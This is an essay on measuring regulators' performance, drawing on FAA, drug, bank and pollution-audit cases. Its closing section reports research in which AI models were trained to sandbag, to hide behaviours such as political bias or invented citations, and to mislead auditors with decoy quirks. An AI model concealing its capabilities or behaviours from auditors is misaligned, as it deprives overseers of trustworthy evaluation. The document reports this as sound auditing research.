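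The team's main worry was how much inspectors differed in their approach to enforcement. In some offices a few inspectors started most of the cases. Industry representatives and FAA managers called such people "rogue inspectors", but the team met several and found them articulate and professional, according to GAO. This matters for satisfaction measures, because the inspectors whom companies like least may be the ones doing their job. The team did not assume that the stricter inspectors were always right, however. (McCabe ran an aerospace consultancy, and another member was a partner in a consultancy's aviation practice, so the team was not wholly detached from the industry.)

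The review team had a recent example of strictness to consider. Within days of the hearing, American Airlines grounded more than 300 MD-80 aircraft because the FAA was about to take action over how the airline had secured some wiring. The airline cancelled 3,100 flights, disrupting the plans of more than 250,000 passengers. Many people thought the FAA had overreacted to the criticism. Even a vice-president of the inspectors' union told FlightGlobal that there was "deep concern" about whether the agency had gone too far. The review team nevertheless wanted the FAA to keep an unambiguous right to ground any aircraft that did not comply with a directive, without having to prove the aircraft was dangerous.

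### A new definition of "customer"

Randy Babbitt, who had served on the review team, became head of the FAA in June 2009. That September he announced that the agency would stop calling airlines customers, according to AviationPros' *FAA Says Airlines Are No Longer its 'Customers'* (2009). It would call them "stakeholders" instead. Phelps' *FAA Administrator Says Airlines Not His 'Customers'* quotes Babbitt as saying, "When we say 'customer,' we're talking about the flying public."

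The FAA renamed the Customer Service Initiative the Consistency and Standardization Initiative, keeping the initials and the appeals process. An FAA manager told FlightGlobal in 2010 that the agency had removed all references to airlines as customers from its policy documents. But in February of that year, Boutris told FRONTLINE that his latest manual still used the word "customer".

Changes to inspection practice probably mattered more than the change of name. The table lists some that the FAA made or proposed by 2010.

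| Weakness in the Southwest case | Change |
|---|---|
| One supervisor could accept a disclosure | The FAA office manager and a more senior airline official must also sign |
| Inspectors left key inspections undone for years | Managers review completed and unassigned inspections every month |
| An inspector could join an airline and deal with former colleagues | A proposed two-year ban on representing the airline to the FAA |
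| Whistleblowers' complaints went back to the managers concerned | A new Office of Audit and Evaluation handles them |

The FAA rejected the inspector general's recommendation to rotate supervisory inspectors between airlines. It estimated that rotation would cost $12 million to $129 million a year, depending on how many staff had to move, and said it would uproot their families. The review team also opposed compulsory rotation, because an inspector needs years to learn how an airline works. It preferred outside reviews of any office whose managers had stayed together for more than three years. Such reviews are cheaper but, unlike the rotation of US bank supervisors, they don't show how two supervisors rate the same company.

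The effect of these changes is hard to judge. FlightGlobal treated about $8 million in proposed fines in early 2010 as evidence of a new attitude, but some of the violations were several years old. The union official said the culture had "radically changed", but also that inspectors considered the FAA's new system for raising safety concerns "useless". An FAA audit found that airlines had complied with 98% of safety directives. That is reassuring about the industry as a whole, but one airline could repeatedly miss an important inspection without changing the average much.

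### Boeing staff and the 737 MAX

The Southwest case concerned Flight Standards. Another branch, Aircraft Certification, decides whether new aircraft designs are safe, and it relies heavily on manufacturers' staff to do so. GAO reported in 2010 that people and organisations outside the FAA performed more than 90% of its certification activities. They generally did the routine work, which left FAA engineers free for new and complex designs.

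In December 2009, 17 of the 19 members of GAO's expert panel said that industry's experience with the Aircraft Certification branch was positive or very positive. Only nine said the same of Flight Standards. The panel, which included a Boeing director and some FAA managers, ranked wider use of company staff second among the changes that would most improve Aircraft Certification.

In 2008, FAA engineers complained that managers had ignored their concerns about the Eclipse 500, a small jet, and rushed its certification. According to the Reason Foundation's *Is There A Problem With FAA's Safety Culture?*, the inspector general and FAA inspectors described pressure from senior staff to finish on schedule.

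Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a new Airbus model, and the FAA certified it in March 2017. Its MCAS software could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings activated the software on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total.

The House committee that had held the Southwest hearing published its final report on the crashes in September 2020. It found that competition with Airbus had put Boeing's staff under pressure over cost and schedule. Boeing had also promised Southwest $1 million per aircraft if pilots who already flew the 737 needed simulator training for the MAX, which gave Boeing a reason to play down what was new. Some Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf knew of safety concerns and did not pass them on. In a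 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure. The committee also found cases in which FAA managers had sided with Boeing against their own engineers.

None of this shows that the Customer Service Initiative caused the crashes. The FAA had delegated certification work long before 2003, and the company staff who kept quiet worked for Boeing. It is more useful to compare these events with the panel's answers in 2009. Industry's good opinion of Aircraft Certification did not reveal its weaknesses, some of which, such as heavy delegation, were strengths from a company's point of view.

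### What Congress did about deadlines

In October 2018, weeks before the first crash, a law told the FAA to set goals for eliminating certification delays and making full use of delegation. Congress changed direction in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act forbids the FAA from giving any employee an award, financial incentive or other compensation for meeting goals about schedules, quotas or deadlines for aircraft certificates. It also requires the FAA to approve the individual company employees who act on its behalf, and penalizes company managers who interfere with their work.

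The ban is narrow. The FAA may still set deadlines and publish how many it meets, as long as nobody's pay depends on meeting them. The ban also covers only certificates for aircraft and their parts, so it would not stop the FAA from rewarding the staff who license airlines for working quickly. But it removes the strongest personal reason for staff who certify aircraft to hurry. The FDA, which regulates drugs, has moved the other way. In 2026 it announced bonuses that reward reviewers for the time they save.

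The FAA still delegates work to Boeing. After the crashes, it took over issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX, which Boeing had done before. In September 2025, it began letting Boeing's staff issue some of these certificates again, alternating weeks with its own inspectors. This resembles the rotation of bank supervisors and could be just as informative. If the FAA's inspectors find more defects in their weeks than Boeing's staff find in theirs, differences between the aircraft are unlikely to be the reason, because they all come from the same production line.

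### How much one agency can prove

The FAA's history shows in detail how a regulator can fail, but it is only weak evidence about whether calling companies customers makes failure more likely. The same policy applied to every FAA office, and investigators looked hardest at the one where inspectors had complained. The inspector general found similar treatment of an inspector who had raised concerns about Northwest Airlines, so Southwest was not the only case. But without figures for the other offices, nobody can say how common such cases were or whether they became more common after 2003.

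The safety record cannot show whether the customer policy did harm either. Stimpson and McCabe noted that US airlines had carried about 1.25 billion people since August 2006 without a death on board. But that record includes the Southwest aircraft with cracked fuselages, because none of them crashed.

The confusion over who the customer was may also have arisen because the FAA runs air traffic control as well as regulating safety, and airlines really are customers of that service. The economist Dorothy Robyn, quoted by the Reason Foundation, argued that businesslike habits suited to air traffic control had spread to the safety regulators, and recommended separating the two functions. Many AI regulators provide no such service, so calling companies "customers" might have less effect there.

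A better test would compare the FAA's own offices, which differed in how often they opened enforcement cases and probably in how seriously they took the initiative. The case against the initiative would be much stronger if enforcement fell most after 2003 in the offices that adopted it most keenly, and if later audits found more missed directives at the airlines those offices oversaw.

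## Keeping speed and satisfaction measures without letting them judge decisions

The drug, bank and aviation cases do not justify abolishing deadlines or ignoring what companies think. An applicant is often the only person outside the agency who knows that a case officer lost a file or asked for the same test twice. The danger comes from scores that rise because the regulator approved an application. An assessor can find those scores with a simple check and fix most of them.

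### Would the score rise if the regulator said yes more often?

A regulator can test whether a measure rewards leniency by recalculating the score for last year's closed cases as if it had approved some of the applications it refused, with the same staff, products and letters. If the score stays the same, the regulator can keep the measure. If the score rises, the regulator should look for a way to remove the effect of the extra approvals. A measure that counts only approvals should come off the scorecard, but the regulator can still publish it as information about the market, as long as nobody treats a higher number as better work.

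The table applies this test to measures from the UK government's dashboard and growth goals, the Health and Safety Executive's report on its own indicators (HSE, 2026), and the CAA's *Our service standards*.

| Measure | Result | Would more approvals raise it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE: industrial safety reports assessed on time | 85% (target 75%) | No | Keep |
| Food Standards Agency: applications "authorised or rejected" | 8 in a quarter | No | Keep |
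| Financial Conduct Authority: firms' satisfaction with phone enquiries | 89% | Probably not | Keep |
| CAA: satisfaction with space licensing | 4 out of 5 | Yes | Repair |
| HSE: pesticide permissions delivered | 830 (target 720) | Unclear | Repair |
| MHRA: AI medical devices reaching the market | None yet | Yes | Drop |

The pesticide figure needs only a clearer definition. HSE explains that "planned permissions" means the mix of applications it expects to process in the year, so a refusal may well count towards the 720. But an official working towards a target for permissions could easily think that only approvals count. HSE could call the permissions "decisions" and publish approvals and refusals separately.

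A speed measure that passes this test does not favour approval directly, but it may still leave examiners too little time to find faults.

### Satisfaction at a fixed approval rate

If 90% of approved applicants and 30% of refused ones are satisfied, raising the approval rate from 50% to 80% lifts overall satisfaction from 60% to 78%, even if service doesn't improve.

The simplest fix is to publish satisfaction separately for approved and refused applicants. If the assessor needs a single number, it can calculate wA + (1 − w)R, where A is the satisfaction of approved applicants, R is that of refused applicants and w is a fixed approval rate. The assessor might set w at the average approval rate of the past five years, without updating it later. The table uses w = 50%.

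| | Approval rate | Approved, satisfied | Refused, satisfied | Ordinary score | Fixed-rate score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 50% | 90% | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| More approvals, same service | 80% | 90% | 30% | 78% | 60% |
| More approvals, worse service | 80% | 85% | 25% | 73% | 55% |

In the last row, both groups are less satisfied than in the first year. The fixed-rate score falls by five points, but the ordinary score rises by 13. The fixed-rate score also corrects for refused applicants who don't return the survey, because their group keeps its weight however few of them answer. Applicants who withdrew should form a third group with its own fixed weight. Otherwise a regulator could improve its score by persuading weak applicants to withdraw before it refused them.

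When few people reply, the fixed-rate score still slightly rewards the regulator for approving applicants who would be unhappy with a refusal. If ten refused applicants reply and three are satisfied, R is 30%. If the regulator had approved one of the seven unhappy applicants, R would have been three out of nine, or 33%, and the fixed-rate score would have been almost two points higher. Combining several years of replies reduces this effect, and the regulator should always publish how many people replied.

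The Legal Ombudsman, which resolves complaints about lawyers in England and Wales, already reports satisfaction separately for people who were happy and unhappy with the outcome. In 2025/26, 91% of consumers who were happy with the outcome were satisfied with the service, compared with 7% of those who were unhappy, according to the Office for Legal Complaints' *OLC Annual Report and Accounts 2025-26*. Among lawyers, the figures were 90% and 26%. The ombudsman has separate targets of 85% for the happy groups and 15% for the unhappy ones, so it cannot make up for poor treatment of the losers by pleasing more winners. A regulator should group people by the decision on file instead of how they feel about it, because a company that won approval with strict conditions might say it was unhappy.

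The same report suggests that satisfaction reveals little about the quality of decisions. The ombudsman's internal reviewers judged that 90% of the investigations they checked had produced a reasonable outcome, up from 65% a year earlier. Over the same period, satisfaction fell by one percentage point among both the happy and the unhappy consumers. The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the reviewers work for the ombudsman and were using a fairly new method.

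### What to ask and when

One of the UK government's growth goals for the Competition and Markets Authority is that businesses should feel it treats them fairly and consistently "regardless of the outcome". That is a sensible aim for a satisfaction measure, but many survey questions do not serve it. The CAA asks space companies how satisfied they were overall with the licensing process, and a company that failed to get a licence will find it hard to keep that out of its answer. HSE's survey combines in one indicator whether an inspection was efficient, was effective and took an appropriate amount of time, but an inspector who missed a dangerous machine could do well on all three.

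Pearson and Fellows (2024), in *Customer Satisfaction overview*, set out the Legal Ombudsman's questions. The survey asks people to judge the service "irrespective of the outcome" and has a separate question about the outcome itself. It also asks whether the decision letter was easy to understand, arrived promptly, described the complaint accurately and made the reasons clear. A regulator could adapt these questions and add a few about plain facts, which leave less room for resentment:

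- Did the letter explain what you would have to change to meet the requirements?
- Did staff treat you with courtesy?
- Did anyone ask for information you had already supplied?
- Did you know when to expect the next step?

Careful wording does not remove the influence of the verdict. In 2024/25, the year of that presentation, satisfaction was 92% among consumers happy with the outcome and 8% among those unhappy with it. Some of the unhappy consumers may have had worse service, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 84 points. A regulator that rewrites its questions still needs to report the two groups separately.

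The regulator can also survey companies before it decides their applications. The ombudsman surveys both sides 40 to 53 days after an investigator receives the case, before either side has won. In 2025/26, 47% of consumers and 48% of lawyers were satisfied at that stage, well below the 65% target, which suggests a problem with the service unrelated to who wins. However, a company with an application pending may be afraid to criticise the regulator, so an early survey needs a convincing promise of anonymity.

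### Who should run the survey and who should answer it

The Legal Ombudsman pays an outside company, DJS Research, to survey people during and after investigations, while the US thrift supervisor collected banks' answers itself. A regulator's board or sponsoring ministry should hold the survey contract, and the research company should choose whom to ask. If the licensing team draws up the list, it can leave out applicants it treated badly.

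The regulator should receive only combined survey results. At the ombudsman, the quality team reads comments from the mid-investigation survey within 24 hours and can ask a team leader to act on a case. Managers may also use comments about a particular case to train the staff member involved. Sharing individual comments carries less risk for an ombudsman, because both sides answer the survey and an investigator who favours one will annoy the other. A licence application has no opposing party, so if the applicant's comments reach the examiner's manager, the examiner has a reason to avoid refusing the application. FAA inspectors had a similar reason to avoid displeasing airlines when airlines could comment on them.

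Companies still need a way to report a rude or incompetent official. A complaints procedure works better for this than a survey, because somebody checks whether the complaint is justified. An earlier version of the CAA's *Service standards* page lists 20 first-stage complaints and 13 upheld complaints for the second quarter of 2026.

Applicants know how the regulator treated them but often have little reason to report what goes wrong later. For the X-ray software, the survey should also include radiologists who use it, patients who reported a missed tumour and employees who warned the regulator about a fault. These employees can say whether anyone acknowledged their warning, investigated it and protected their identity. There may be only a handful of them each year, and publishing percentages could identify someone, so an independent reviewer should interview them instead.

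A patient who complains about a product will probably be happier if the regulator bans it, so a survey of complainants can reward excessive strictness, just as a survey of applicants can reward leniency. The assessor should split complainants' answers by outcome too, and keep them separate from companies' answers. The Financial Conduct Authority separates firms' and consumers' ratings of its contact centre, which reveals a difference that a combined average would hide. Between 2022/23 and 2024/25, firms' satisfaction with its phone service rose from 84% to 89%, while consumers' satisfaction fell from 91% to 90%.

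### Repairing a deadline

The Legal Ombudsman once aimed to resolve 40% of cases within 56 days, 70% within 90 and 95% within 180. It missed these targets and later said they had "over-emphasised rapid resolutions, leading to a sacrifice in quality", according to Legal Futures' *Complaints against lawyers fall to their lowest level yet*. A deadline is less likely to have this effect if the regulator can pause the clock for good reasons and has to show when it did.

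It helps to count the applicant's time separately. Suppose the regulator works on the X-ray software for 60 days, asks for missing data, waits 90 days for an answer and takes another 40 days to decide. The regulator has used 100 days and the company 90, while patients have waited 190. The FDA's *MDUFA Performance Goals and Procedures, Fiscal Years 2028 Through 2032*, a draft set of targets for medical devices, would require the agency to publish all three figures. The FDA and the device industry agreed on the draft after months of negotiation, according to RAPS's *MDUFA VI draft commitment letter details enhancements performance goals*.

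When the FDA sends a company a letter listing major deficiencies, the clock stops on the agency's own review time, so a reviewer who is running late could send an unnecessary letter to stop it. Under the draft, each letter must state the basis for the deficiencies, a supervisor must check it before it is sent, and auditors examine such letters every year. The draft also sets a shared goal for total time, which keeps running after a letter is sent. For devices similar to one already on sale, the goal is to cut the average from 128 days in 2028 to 112 in 2032.

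Regulators can also delay the start of the measured time by calling an application incomplete. The CAA's targets apply only once it has a correct and complete application. That is fair to the CAA, but it should also publish the time since the first submission and the share of applications it sends back. The FDA's draft includes regular figures on submissions the agency does not accept for review.

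A reasoned refusal should count as a completed case. For the FDA's most demanding type of device application, the draft counts approval, denial and withdrawal as decisions, and it requires the agency to publish how often it refuses applications and how often companies withdraw them. The refusal has to give reasons that the applicant can answer or appeal against. Otherwise, a hurried examiner could meet the deadline by refusing every difficult case.

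Some cases need more time. The FDA's draft allows 180 of the agency's own days for most such applications, but 320 if an outside committee has to advise on them. For unforeseeable delays, a senior official from outside the review team should approve the extension, record the reason and set a new date. The regulator should report extended cases separately. If they counted as on time, managers could keep any delay out of the results by approving an extension, much as the US thrift supervisor changed its definition of success.

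Averages hide both neglected cases and hurried ones. If a regulator decides eight applications in 50 days each and leaves two hard ones open, its average is 50 days. If it finally decides those two after 450 days, the average for all ten becomes 130. The FDA avoids the misleading early figure by waiting until it has decided nearly all of a given year's applications. The Financial Conduct Authority publishes quartiles. In late 2025, it decided a quarter of new-firm applications within 91 days, half within 128 and three-quarters within 187. Quartiles show long waits, but detecting a rush like the one before drug deadlines requires weekly counts of decisions. An auditor could then compare files from the busiest week with files from quieter ones.

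Managers should use these figures to decide where they need more staff, but should not base anyone's pay on them, a rule the FAA must already follow for staff who certify aircraft.

### The CAA's drone figures

The CAA publishes separate figures for two kinds of drone application. Simple ones follow a risk assessment the CAA has already written and cover flights within the pilot's sight, such as roof inspections. Complex ones need their own risk assessment, because the drone will fly out of sight, fly close to people or drop things. The table combines figures from the government's dashboard with later ones from the CAA.

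| Quarter | Complex applications received | Complex applications approved | Complex applications issued within 90 days | Simple applicants satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 36 | 5 | 75% | 87% |
| October–December 2025 | 44 | 8 | 25% | 86% |
| January–March 2026 | 62 | 18 | 50% | 74% |
| April–June 2026 | 75 | 34 | 12.5% | 71% |
| July–September 2026 | 79 | 56 | 30.35% | 100% |

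Demand has more than doubled in a year, and the CAA now approves about eleven times as many complex applications per quarter. Operators waiting to deliver medicines by drone will welcome this real increase in output.

In the last quarter of 2025/26 the CAA received 62 complex applications and approved 18. These figures do not give an approval rate, because some of the 18 probably arrived in earlier quarters and many of the 62 may still have been open in March. The ratio of approvals to applications received rose from 29% that quarter to 71% by the summer. The CAA might have lowered its standards, worked through a backlog or received better applications. It publishes no refusals or withdrawals for these applications, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

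The timing figure covers applications "issued" within 90 days, which seems to mean approvals only, so a prompt and well-argued refusal would not count. The figure also falls when the CAA approves an application that has already waited 200 days. It was 50% in January–March, which would be nine of 18 approvals, and 30.35% in July–September, which would be 17 of 56. The CAA therefore probably issued more quick approvals while its score got worse, and a manager who wanted to protect the score would leave the oldest applications waiting. The base of the percentage is also uncertain. The 12.5% for April–June cannot be a share of that quarter's 34 approvals, because four would be 11.8% and five would be 14.7%.

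The satisfaction scores come from applicants with simple cases, so they cannot show how the CAA handles complex ones. The CAA said it had too few answers about complex cases to publish a reliable figure. The score for simple cases rose from 71% to 100% in one quarter, which may also reflect a small number of answers, but the CAA does not state how many people replied.

Most of this is easy to fix. For the 62 applications it received in January–March, the CAA could publish how many had been approved, refused, returned as incomplete, withdrawn by the applicant or left undecided by the end of the year, and how long the CAA and the applicants each took. Once there were several quarters of data, an assessor could have an independent expert read a sample of applications from each quarter to check whether approvals were rising because applications had improved. The table would still not show whether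 the drones flew safely.

### Would this protect slow regulators?

Ministers may worry that a regulator will take its time if it can stop the clock, document extensions and refuse applications. The CAA's record shows that speed figures can expose a bad service. In January–March 2026 it processed only 35% of the aircraft engineer licences that need a technical assessment on time, against a target of 90%. The figure rose to 73% in the next quarter and 91% in the one after. Publishing the figures may not have caused the recovery, but it let engineers and ministers see the failure and check that it had ended. The proposals here would keep that measure.

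The repaired measures also make it harder for a regulator to hide delays. Total time shows when it has been sending needless questions, and following every application from a given quarter shows which ones it has neglected. The regulator also has to publish how many extensions it uses, so overuse is visible.

Fear of blame can still make officials too cautious, but a satisfaction target would reward them as much for approving a bad cancer detector as a good one. Independent experts could instead re-examine a sample of refusals and report how many the regulator should have approved. If ministers still think the regulator is too cautious, they can state publicly how much more risk it should accept. Parliament can debate that statement, whereas a satisfaction target can raise risk without anyone having chosen to.

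## Testing whether the regulator finds what it should

A regulator can answer promptly, treat applicants well and still miss a dangerous product. An assessor therefore needs to estimate its detection rate, which is the share of serious problems it finds. The regulator's own records are not enough for this because they leave out flaws that nobody noticed.

### Why a count of violations misleads

The number of violations a regulator records is the number that exist multiplied by its detection rate. If the AI products in a country's hospitals have 25 serious flaws and the regulator finds 80% of them, it reports 20. It would also report 20 if the products had 200 flaws and it found 10%. Similarly, *Black Sheep or Scapegoats* (Buechel and Muehlheusser, 2016) notes that a manager who reports few breaches of a company's code of conduct may have well-behaved staff or may not be looking for breaches.

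Changes over time are just as ambiguous. If fines fall by half, companies may have improved or inspectors may have become less thorough. A target for the number of violations found would add to the ambiguity, since inspectors could meet it by recording minor ones such as missing signatures.

The amount of inspection isn't a good substitute either. Senior managers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission once estimated that inspectors witness or otherwise evaluate about 5% of a nuclear plant's activities each year, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. But inspectors watch far more emergency generator maintenance than light bulb changes, so they may well find more than 5% of the serious problems. Learning how many more requires collecting evidence that the regulator's ordinary work doesn't produce.

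### Examining closed cases again

An assessor can start with decisions the regulator has already made:

1. Draw a random sample of closed cases, including approvals, refusals and withdrawals.
2. Remove the verdict, the first examiner's name and anything that came to light later.
3. Give the files to an independent team, with the evidence the first examiner had.
4. Ask a third expert to decide which of the reported flaws are real and which appear on both lists.

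Suppose the regulator found 40 serious flaws in these cases and the independent team finds 30, including 20 that the regulator found. The regulator caught 20 of the team's 30 flaws, or 67%. If it caught the same share of all the flaws, the total is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The two lists contain 50 different flaws, so both sides missed about ten. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

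The 67% is based on only 30 flaws, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 81%. The estimate also assumes that a flaw the team found is no more likely to be on the regulator's list than one the team missed. In practice, the team and the regulator will tend to find the same easy flaws.

This can make a poor regulator look good. Suppose the files contain 100 flaws, of which 40 are easy to find and 60 are hard. The regulator finds 32 easy flaws and eight hard ones, while the team finds 24 easy flaws and six hard ones. By chance they would share about 19 of the easy flaws and one of the hard ones. The totals are again 40, 30 and 20, so the formula still gives 60 flaws and a detection rate of 67%, although the true rate is 40%.

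Separate estimates for easy and hard flaws reduce the error. Here they give about 40 easy flaws (32 × 24 / 19) and 48 hard ones (8 × 6 / 1), or 88 in total. But the estimate for hard flaws depends on the one hard flaw that both sides found, and a second would halve it. Having the team work differently from the regulator may help more, for example by running the X-ray software on new scans instead of rereading the company's studies. If both sides use the same AI model to read applications, they will probably miss the same flaws.

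False alarms by the team make the regulator's detection rate look too low. Suppose the regulator found 20 of the team's 30 flaws, or 67%. If five of the flaws it missed turn out to be harmless, it actually found 20 of 25, or 80%.

Some assessors may prefer to report how often the two examiners reached the same verdict. That figure can be high by chance. Two examiners who each approved 90% of files at random would agree on 82% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement and, in this example, turns 88% agreement into a score of 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) says kappa suits cases where the same two people judge every file, but warns that raters can agree perfectly about distorted material.

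Second examinations can also reveal false refusals, which the studies of drug deadlines could not measure. They mainly require expert time. If one review takes 100 hours, repeating 50 takes 5,000 hours, or about three people's work for a year. Their main weakness is that neither examiner can find a problem that the company left out of the file.

### Random inspections and the Gujarat experiment

Somebody has to look at products in use to find those problems. The assessor lists every product or company under the regulator's supervision, picks some at random and has inspectors examine them thoroughly, without notice. The choice must be random because the companies a regulator already suspects are not typical.

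Suppose inspectors examine 200 of 2,000 approved devices and find serious flaws in ten, or 5%. Probably about 100 of the 2,000 are then flawed. If the regulator's ordinary work had identified 40 of those, its detection rate is about 40%, although with a sample this size it could be anywhere from 22% to 73%.

Most random inspections find nothing, and they take inspectors away from companies that have given cause for concern. If only one device in 1,000 had a serious flaw, 200 random inspections would have an 82% chance of finding none. Random inspection therefore works best for finding fairly common problems.

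It can also change how inspectors and companies behave. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants there had been required to choose and pay a private firm to audit them each year. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably skipping some readings.

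The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and lasted two years. About half the plants kept the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- They sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks.
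- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy, with 52,500 rupees per audit for the most accurate half of the auditors and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter.

Under the old system, auditors made up many of their readings. They reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles (soot and dust) from their boilers, but repeat readings showed that 59% of plants exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this to about 5%.

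Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than those under the old system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because their waste water was cleaner. The dirtiest plants made most of the reduction, probably because the regulator keeps its harshest penalties for extreme readings. The share of readings within the limit barely rose. A few very dirty plants under the old system also increased the measured effect, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

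Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so we cannot tell from the experiment how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy payments began, which suggests the payments helped. The old system had already barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but this had not prevented false reports, presumably because the next firm also needed to please the plant.

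This is strong evidence about private auditors but weaker evidence about public examiners, whose pay doesn't depend on one company's goodwill. It matters most where an AI regulator relies on tests that companies commission. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of the leading AI developers, with standard terms to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. It also recommends a body that audits the auditors and calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. The Gujarat results suggest that such a body should repeat a random sample of audits.

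### Rotating examiners

A regulator can compare its own examiners much as the rotation study compared US bank supervisors. It moves them between companies every year or two, at random or on a fixed timetable, and compares what each one finds. It would carry out most of these inspections anyway, so the main drawbacks are having to move staff and losing their knowledge of a company, as happened at the FAA.

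The table gives an invented example in which two inspectors each visit the same two plants many times. Each figure is the share of visits on which the inspector recorded a violation.

| | Inspector X | Inspector Y |
|---|---|---|
| Plant A | 48% | 24% |
| Plant B | 24% | 12% |

Inspector X finds twice as many violations as Inspector Y at both plants. If X had visited only Plant B and Y only Plant A, both would have recorded 24%, and the plants would have looked equally safe.

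The economist Jonathan Feinstein developed a statistical method for separating the two effects. *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Feinstein 1989) used data from more than 1,000 inspections by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and *Detection Controlled Estimation* (Feinstein 1990) named the method.

Let F be the chance that a plant has a violation, which depends on features of the plant such as its age. Let G be the chance that the inspector finds a violation if there is one, which depends on features of the inspector such as experience. An inspection records a violation with probability FG. It records nothing with probability 1 − FG, because either the plant was clean or the inspector missed something. The likelihood of the whole set of records is

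L = ∏ FᵢGᵢ (inspections that found a violation) × ∏ (1 − FᵢGᵢ) (inspections that found none).

The researcher writes each F and G as a function of the plant's and the inspector's features, then uses a computer to search for the coefficients that maximize L.

This method works only if something affects detection without affecting violations, such as a timetable that decides which inspector visits. *Testing efficacy with detection controlled estimation* (Bradford, Kleit and colleagues, 2001) relied on measurements from several inspectors or inspection technologies. It applied the method to patients with high blood pressure and estimated that telemedicine missed 7% fewer cases than in-person visits. The method can mislead if managers send their best inspectors to the worst plants, or if a plant behaves better when it expects a strict inspector.

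Even with a perfect timetable, the records can show that X finds twice the share of violations that Y does, but not what share either one misses. The figures in the table would arise if Plant A had a violation on 60% of visits and Plant B on 30%, while X found 80% of violations and Y found 40%. They would also arise if the plants had violations on 96% and 48% of visits, and X found only 50% and Y 25%. Feinstein's method relies partly on an assumed mathematical form for F and G to distinguish such cases. An assessor should therefore trust its ranking of inspectors more than its estimate of the overall detection rate.

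In the nuclear study, Feinstein also allowed for violations that last from one inspection to the next. These are informative because if an inspector finds a fault in June that already existed in January, the January inspector missed it. Feinstein used the models to study how detection rates varied among inspectors and to rank plants by how prone they were to violations. Ranking plants by the raw number of violations found would have penalised those with good inspectors.

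### Seeded tests

In a seeded test, the assessor plants a flaw, so it knows the right answer in advance. For the X-ray software, the assessor could alter a copy of a sound product so that it misses tumours on scans from older machines. Outside radiologists would confirm that the flaw is serious and that a competent examiner could find it. A cooperating company would then submit the altered copy as an ordinary application, and the assessor would reveal the test after the regulator's decision but before any hospital could buy the software.

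Some of the test cases must have no planted flaw. Approving more products does not improve a regulator's detection rate, so the measure does not reward leniency, but without sound cases it rewards excessive strictness. A regulator that rejected all of ten flawed products and ten sound ones would have a detection rate of 100%, but it would also have made ten false refusals.

A believable application for a seeded test can take months to prepare, and examining it takes examiners' time away from real applicants. The tests also need legal authority, since a false application might otherwise be an offence. There will therefore be few tests, which makes the results imprecise. If a regulator found 14 of 20 planted flaws, its true rate on flaws of that kind could be anywhere from 48% to 85%. Examiners may also recognise a test and take more care than usual, so the assessor should keep the timing and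 design secret.

### Audits of AI models with planted flaws

AI researchers have run many seeded tests, in which they train a model to have a hidden fault and ask people or other AI systems to find it. They have mostly used these tests to compare auditing methods rather than to assess a regulator.

The UK AI Security Institute took part in an exercise of this kind on sandbagging, in which a model conceals how capable it is. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team prepared five models, two of which performed worse in tests than they could, and another team had to identify those two. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified only one model correctly. They had missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged all three that were not sandbagging. The first team had given those three odd habits, such as switching languages, to mislead the auditors.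 With another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models, the auditors found the sandbagging model they had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly.

A score that counted only planted flaws would have left out the false accusations. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that the exercise is too small to give a detection rate. It did show that training on a single correct answer is a useful remedy, because this brought the sandbagging models up to their full performance. The training also improved some models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging.

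In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger exercise with an AI system, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the investigator. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations. They also trained the models not to reveal the behaviour when asked. The investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools.

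| What the investigator could use | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and reports from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat and a tool that steers the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and a second AI model that writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |

Extra tools sometimes made the investigator worse. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, which sent the investigator after false leads. In other runs it had the right evidence but misread it. For example, Petri's reports described one model growing more enthusiastic over a conversation. This was the planted behaviour, but the investigator mistook it for flattery. An assessor should therefore test the whole examination, because a regulator with good tools can still draw the wrong conclusion.

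These rates are specific to a small model that is no longer current, and a stronger investigator would probably do better. The scoring was also generous, because the investigator could make ten guesses per run and succeeded if any was right. A regulator that listed ten possible faults for every real one would be of little use to a company or a patient.

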